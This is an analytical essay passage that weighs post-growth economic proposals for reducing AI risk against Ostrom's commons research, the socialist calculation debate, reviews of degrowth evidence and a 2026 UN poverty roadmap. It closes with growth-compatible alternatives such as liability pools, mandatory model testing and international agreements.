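Economists classify goods by whether it is practical to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work O'Neill and colleagues cite, mostly studied "common-pool resources" such as fisheries, which are hard to keep people out of and can be used up. The parts of AI don't fit this description very well.

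| | Can others be excluded? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights on a company's servers | Yes | No | Club good |
| Published model weights | No | No | Public good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Safety from an AI catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Copying them doesn't wear them out, although every copy needs chips to run. Publishing them prevents a company from controlling who uses them, but makes a dangerous model almost impossible to withdraw. Computing power is an ordinary private good that governments could choose to share. People provide too little safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they help pay for it.

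The comparison works better for risk. If each of five developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. If people were willing to accept only 1% in total, each developer would use up part of that allowance, as each boat uses up part of a shared stock of fish.

Ostrom found that some communities had managed shared resources for centuries without private ownership or central government control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. From such cases, Ostrom identified conditions that successful commons tend to share: it is clear who may use the resource, users help make the rules, someone monitors them, and penalties start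 small and increase for repeat offenders. In larger systems, local groups work within wider ones.

AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. But AI is harder to monitor than grazing, because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Small penalties for first offences suit a villager who grazes one cow too many, but would be far too weak for an offence that might kill everyone. Ostrom's villagers also expected their families to live beside each other for generations, which gave them a reason to keep their promises. A developer who thinks the first superintelligence will decide the future has much less reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

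O'Neill and his co-authors also recommend what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which several authorities make rules at different levels with some independence. The United States already does this a little. According to Amodei, Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about their safety procedures, and also asked for a federal standard. One state can try a rule, and others can copy it if it works. The approach is less suited to a danger that can start anywhere, because governments with strict rules can't protect themselves from a disaster that starts in a place without them.

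The study also proposes citizens' assemblies, which would be well placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Members chosen by lot would have no special stake in a laboratory and would gain little if it beat its rivals. However, an assembly could decide only for its own country.

### Could AGI replace markets?

In the most radical part of their paper, O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could allow societies to distribute goods according to need instead of ability to pay. AI would work out several plans within environmental limits, and citizens would choose among them by direct democracy. They write that the usual objection to planning is that the calculations are too difficult, and that AGI might remove that constraint.

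This covers only part of a dispute that began in 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without markets for machines and materials, he argued, it would have no prices for comparing their uses. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. By the 1960s Lange thought a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second.

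Friedrich Hayek objected instead that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and that many of them concern a particular place and moment. In his example, the price of tin rises when a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

The planner's problem can be written as

minimise Σ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ nᵢ for every need i

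Here xⱼ is how much of activity j people do, cⱼ is the resources it uses, aᵢⱼ is how much it contributes to need i, and nᵢ is how much of that need people have. A powerful computer can find the best x, but someone has to supply c, a and n because the computer can't work them out from the equations.

People may also have reasons to supply false numbers, and more computing power doesn't remove those reasons. Suppose a factory can make 120 dialysis machines and two hospitals ask for 100 each, although one could manage with 40 and the other with 80. Both exaggerate because they lose nothing by asking for more. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year.

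AGI might still do much better than Soviet planners. It could estimate hospitals' needs from patients' records, or interview millions of people at once. But this would require close surveillance, and some facts don't exist until people make a choice. A nurse may not know how much extra pay would make a night shift worthwhile until somebody offers it. Large companies do a lot of internal planning, but they rely on prices set in outside markets, and their customers can leave.

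O'Neill and colleagues are right that markets also have a serious flaw. A rich person can outbid a poor one for medicine that the poor person needs more. Many countries have therefore provided health care and schooling according to need since long before AI. Such planning works best where needs are similar and easy to observe, as with vaccines or clean water, and less well for clothes or restaurants.

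Letting citizens vote on an AI's plans is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. An AI that chose which plans to offer and described their effects would have similar power, even if citizens had the final vote. In any case, planning by AGI can't make the development of AGI safer, because people would have to build a trustworthy AGI first.

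### How good is the evidence for post-growth?

Economists Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh doubt that post-growth researchers have done enough to support such large proposals. In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), they examined 561 publications with "degrowth", "post-growth" or a variant in the title.

| Method | Publications |
|---|---|
| Theoretical model | 9 |
| Model using real data | 8 |
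| Quantitative data analysis | 31 |
| Qualitative data analysis | 23 |
| None of these | 490 |

They classed the last group, almost 90% of the total, as opinion rather than analysis. Many of the others used small or unusual samples, such as ten interviews about unpaid work in one German town, or an American ecovillage with about 30 residents. Savin and van den Bergh also found that researchers listed many policies but rarely tested whether they would work or whether voters would accept them. The term "political feasibility" appeared in only four titles, abstracts or keyword lists.

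Parrique replies that the search missed much of the best work. It left out a 2018 paper by O'Neill and others that measured how well countries meet social needs within planetary boundaries, because its title contained neither search term. It also left out the paper that introduced EUROGREEN, even though that paper explicitly simulates degrowth. EUROGREEN is one of the two models O'Neill and colleagues recommend for studying AI. The ecological economist Julia Steinberger says her project on degrowth produced 33 papers, about half of which used data or models, and that only two would have qualified.

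He also fairly objects to the word "opinion" for theory, since Kate Raworth had to devise the Doughnut before anyone could measure it. His objection that the sample included editorials and other short pieces matters less, because even if none of the 84 items in that mixed category used data or models, 85% of the rest would still use neither.

The choice of search terms matters much more. Van Eynde, Dillman and colleagues (2026), including O'Neill, cite a later review in *What is required for a post-growth model?* that found 75 modelling studies, compared with Savin and van den Bergh's 17. In their own review, Kallis and colleagues chose not to search by title and instead selected what they considered the most important work. That solves the problem of missing papers, but it also means that leading supporters of a field were choosing the evidence for it.

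Simulations of Canada and France give some support to the idea that a rich country could manage without growth. In them, slower growth led to much better results for the climate, while shorter working hours kept people employed and redistribution reduced inequality. Public debt rose, but not to levels the modellers considered unsustainable. However, Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't calibrate such changes from historical experience, because no country has made them. Van Eynde and colleagues add that a good model must distinguish a planned transition from a recession. The simulations therefore show that the policies could work together if people responded as the modellers assumed. The simulations don't include AI, so they can't show that the policies would make it safer.

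### Would voters accept it, and could one country do it alone?

Researchers disagree about public support for post-growth partly because they ask different questions. Kallis and colleagues cite survey research in which most Europeans favour post-growth. Savin and van den Bergh reply that people asked more specific questions show more support for green growth, or for ignoring GDP, than for degrowth. In a Canadian survey of 1,250 people, "sustainable degrowth" received by far the worst reaction of the terms tested, while "postgrowth" was neutral. In *Growth, Degrowth, and Relative Decline*, the blogger watttheecon makes a similar objection to a survey in Britain and the United States, which asked about an attractive set of policies without mentioning that output or incomes might fall.

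Politicians also have a practical reason to want growth. When an economy grows, a government can give poor people more without taking anything from the rich, but without growth one group can gain only if another loses. Kallis and colleagues cite research on the German parliament which found that policy stayed focused on growth, whatever individual members believed, because growth eased such conflicts.

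Kallis and his co-authors acknowledge that a country that acted alone could also lose investment and international influence. If it stopped growing while its rivals grew by 2% a year, after 20 years its economy would be a third smaller than if it had kept pace. Powerful AI could make the gap far larger. If a rival grew by 18% a year, as in the study's AGI scenario, its economy would be more than five times its original size after ten years. Few governments would accept such a gap if they thought the rival might turn its wealth into weapons.

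Kallis and colleagues suggest "post-growth clubs", whose members would adopt the same policies and penalise countries that stayed out. They see the Wellbeing Economy Governments partnership as an early step. It includes Scotland, Iceland, New Zealand, Wales, Finland and Canada. None of these governments controls a leading AI company, and a trade penalty large enough to deter the United States or China would also be very expensive for the club.

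### The 2026 dispute over a UN roadmap

These questions reached a much wider audience in June 2026. Olivier De Schutter, who had spent six years as the United Nations' independent expert on extreme poverty, had published a "Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth" in April, with contributions from more than 400 people. His successor presented it to the UN Human Rights Council on 25 June, according to Raja (2026), in *UN: Rights expert calls for paradigm shift in global anti-poverty efforts*. RIPESS, a network that signed the roadmap, counts 80 policy measures in it. They include a public employment guarantee, a basic income and shorter working hours, which are also in O'Neill and colleagues' table of remedies for AI.

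De Schutter, Stiglitz and colleagues called growth "a doomed strategy" in their Guardian article *We Economists have done the Maths*. Critics replied that growth is what rescues people from poverty. Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026) cites the World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay, who found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rise at about the same rate as average incomes. The Washington Examiner's *Three hundred fifty economists just told the poor to stop waiting* predicts that the roadmap's policies would hurt the people they are meant to help.

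Some of this criticism doesn't apply to De Schutter and colleagues, who say that many low-income countries still need growth to build roads, hospitals and schools. Parrique also points out in *A response to the Financial Times* that Dollar and Kraay measured how the poor share in growth, not whether poverty can fall without it. But he goes too far in saying that their finding is no proof that growth reduces poverty. If average income doubles and the poorest fifth keep the same share, someone in that fifth living on $2 a day will typically have $4.

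The dispute over rich countries is more evenly balanced. The Financial Times' *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (2026) reports new research in which life satisfaction kept rising with GDP, even in the United States, after the researchers adjusted for changes in how people judge their lives. Parrique replies that the data end in 2008 and that the researchers thought the truth was probably between a large rise and none.

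Both opponents and sympathisers question how such plans could be carried out. spiked's *The dystopia of a world without growth* (2026), a hostile commentary, calls the roadmap "extremely vague" about how anyone would achieve such a future. Otchere (2026), in *The UN's 'Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty' cannot survive reality*, on a website run by the environmentalist Post Carbon Institute, calls such plans humane and socially just but says they reveal roads "that cannot be taken". Kallis and colleagues count the politics of the transition among their field's open questions. This gap is especially serious for AI because governments may have only a few years to act.

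### Rules within a growing economy

Governments could reduce many of the same risks without giving up growth, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Ordinary liability fails for the largest disasters because the damages could exceed what any company is worth. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each operator must buy insurance and contribute up to about $160 million per reactor if any other operator has a serious accident. This gives companies a reason to care about their competitors' safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute that inspects all their plants. A similar pool for AI could encourage laboratories to monitor each other's safety, although it could not compensate anyone if AI caused human extinction.

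Mandatory testing acts earlier. Amodei proposes independent testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government inspects. He accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and says this was a reason to require only openness while the risks were unclear. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, and that much stricter rules may be necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than like aircraft.

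Such a rule addresses the race directly, because a company can't gain a lead by skipping a test that everyone must pass. In the two-team race with a 50% chance of disaster, if a regulator could enforce a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 10% without any change in anyone's desire for profit or growth. Each team would still be equally likely to win, and the expected value of the race to each would rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

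The 0.9 would be difficult to enforce. Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. Two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI testers would need access, expertise and enough independence to refuse a powerful company. A rule that applied only before release would also miss dangers inside the laboratory, where developers may use a new model for months to build the next one.

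National rules can't bind foreign developers, so reducing the largest risks would also require an international agreement. In 1987, governments that were all pursuing growth agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later helped poorer members pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, and production of the chemicals has almost ended. As with those chemicals, governments could start by monitoring a few manufacturers, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas a government that expects AGI to give it military superiority has no safe substitute and would need strong evidence that its rivals had stopped before it stopped too.
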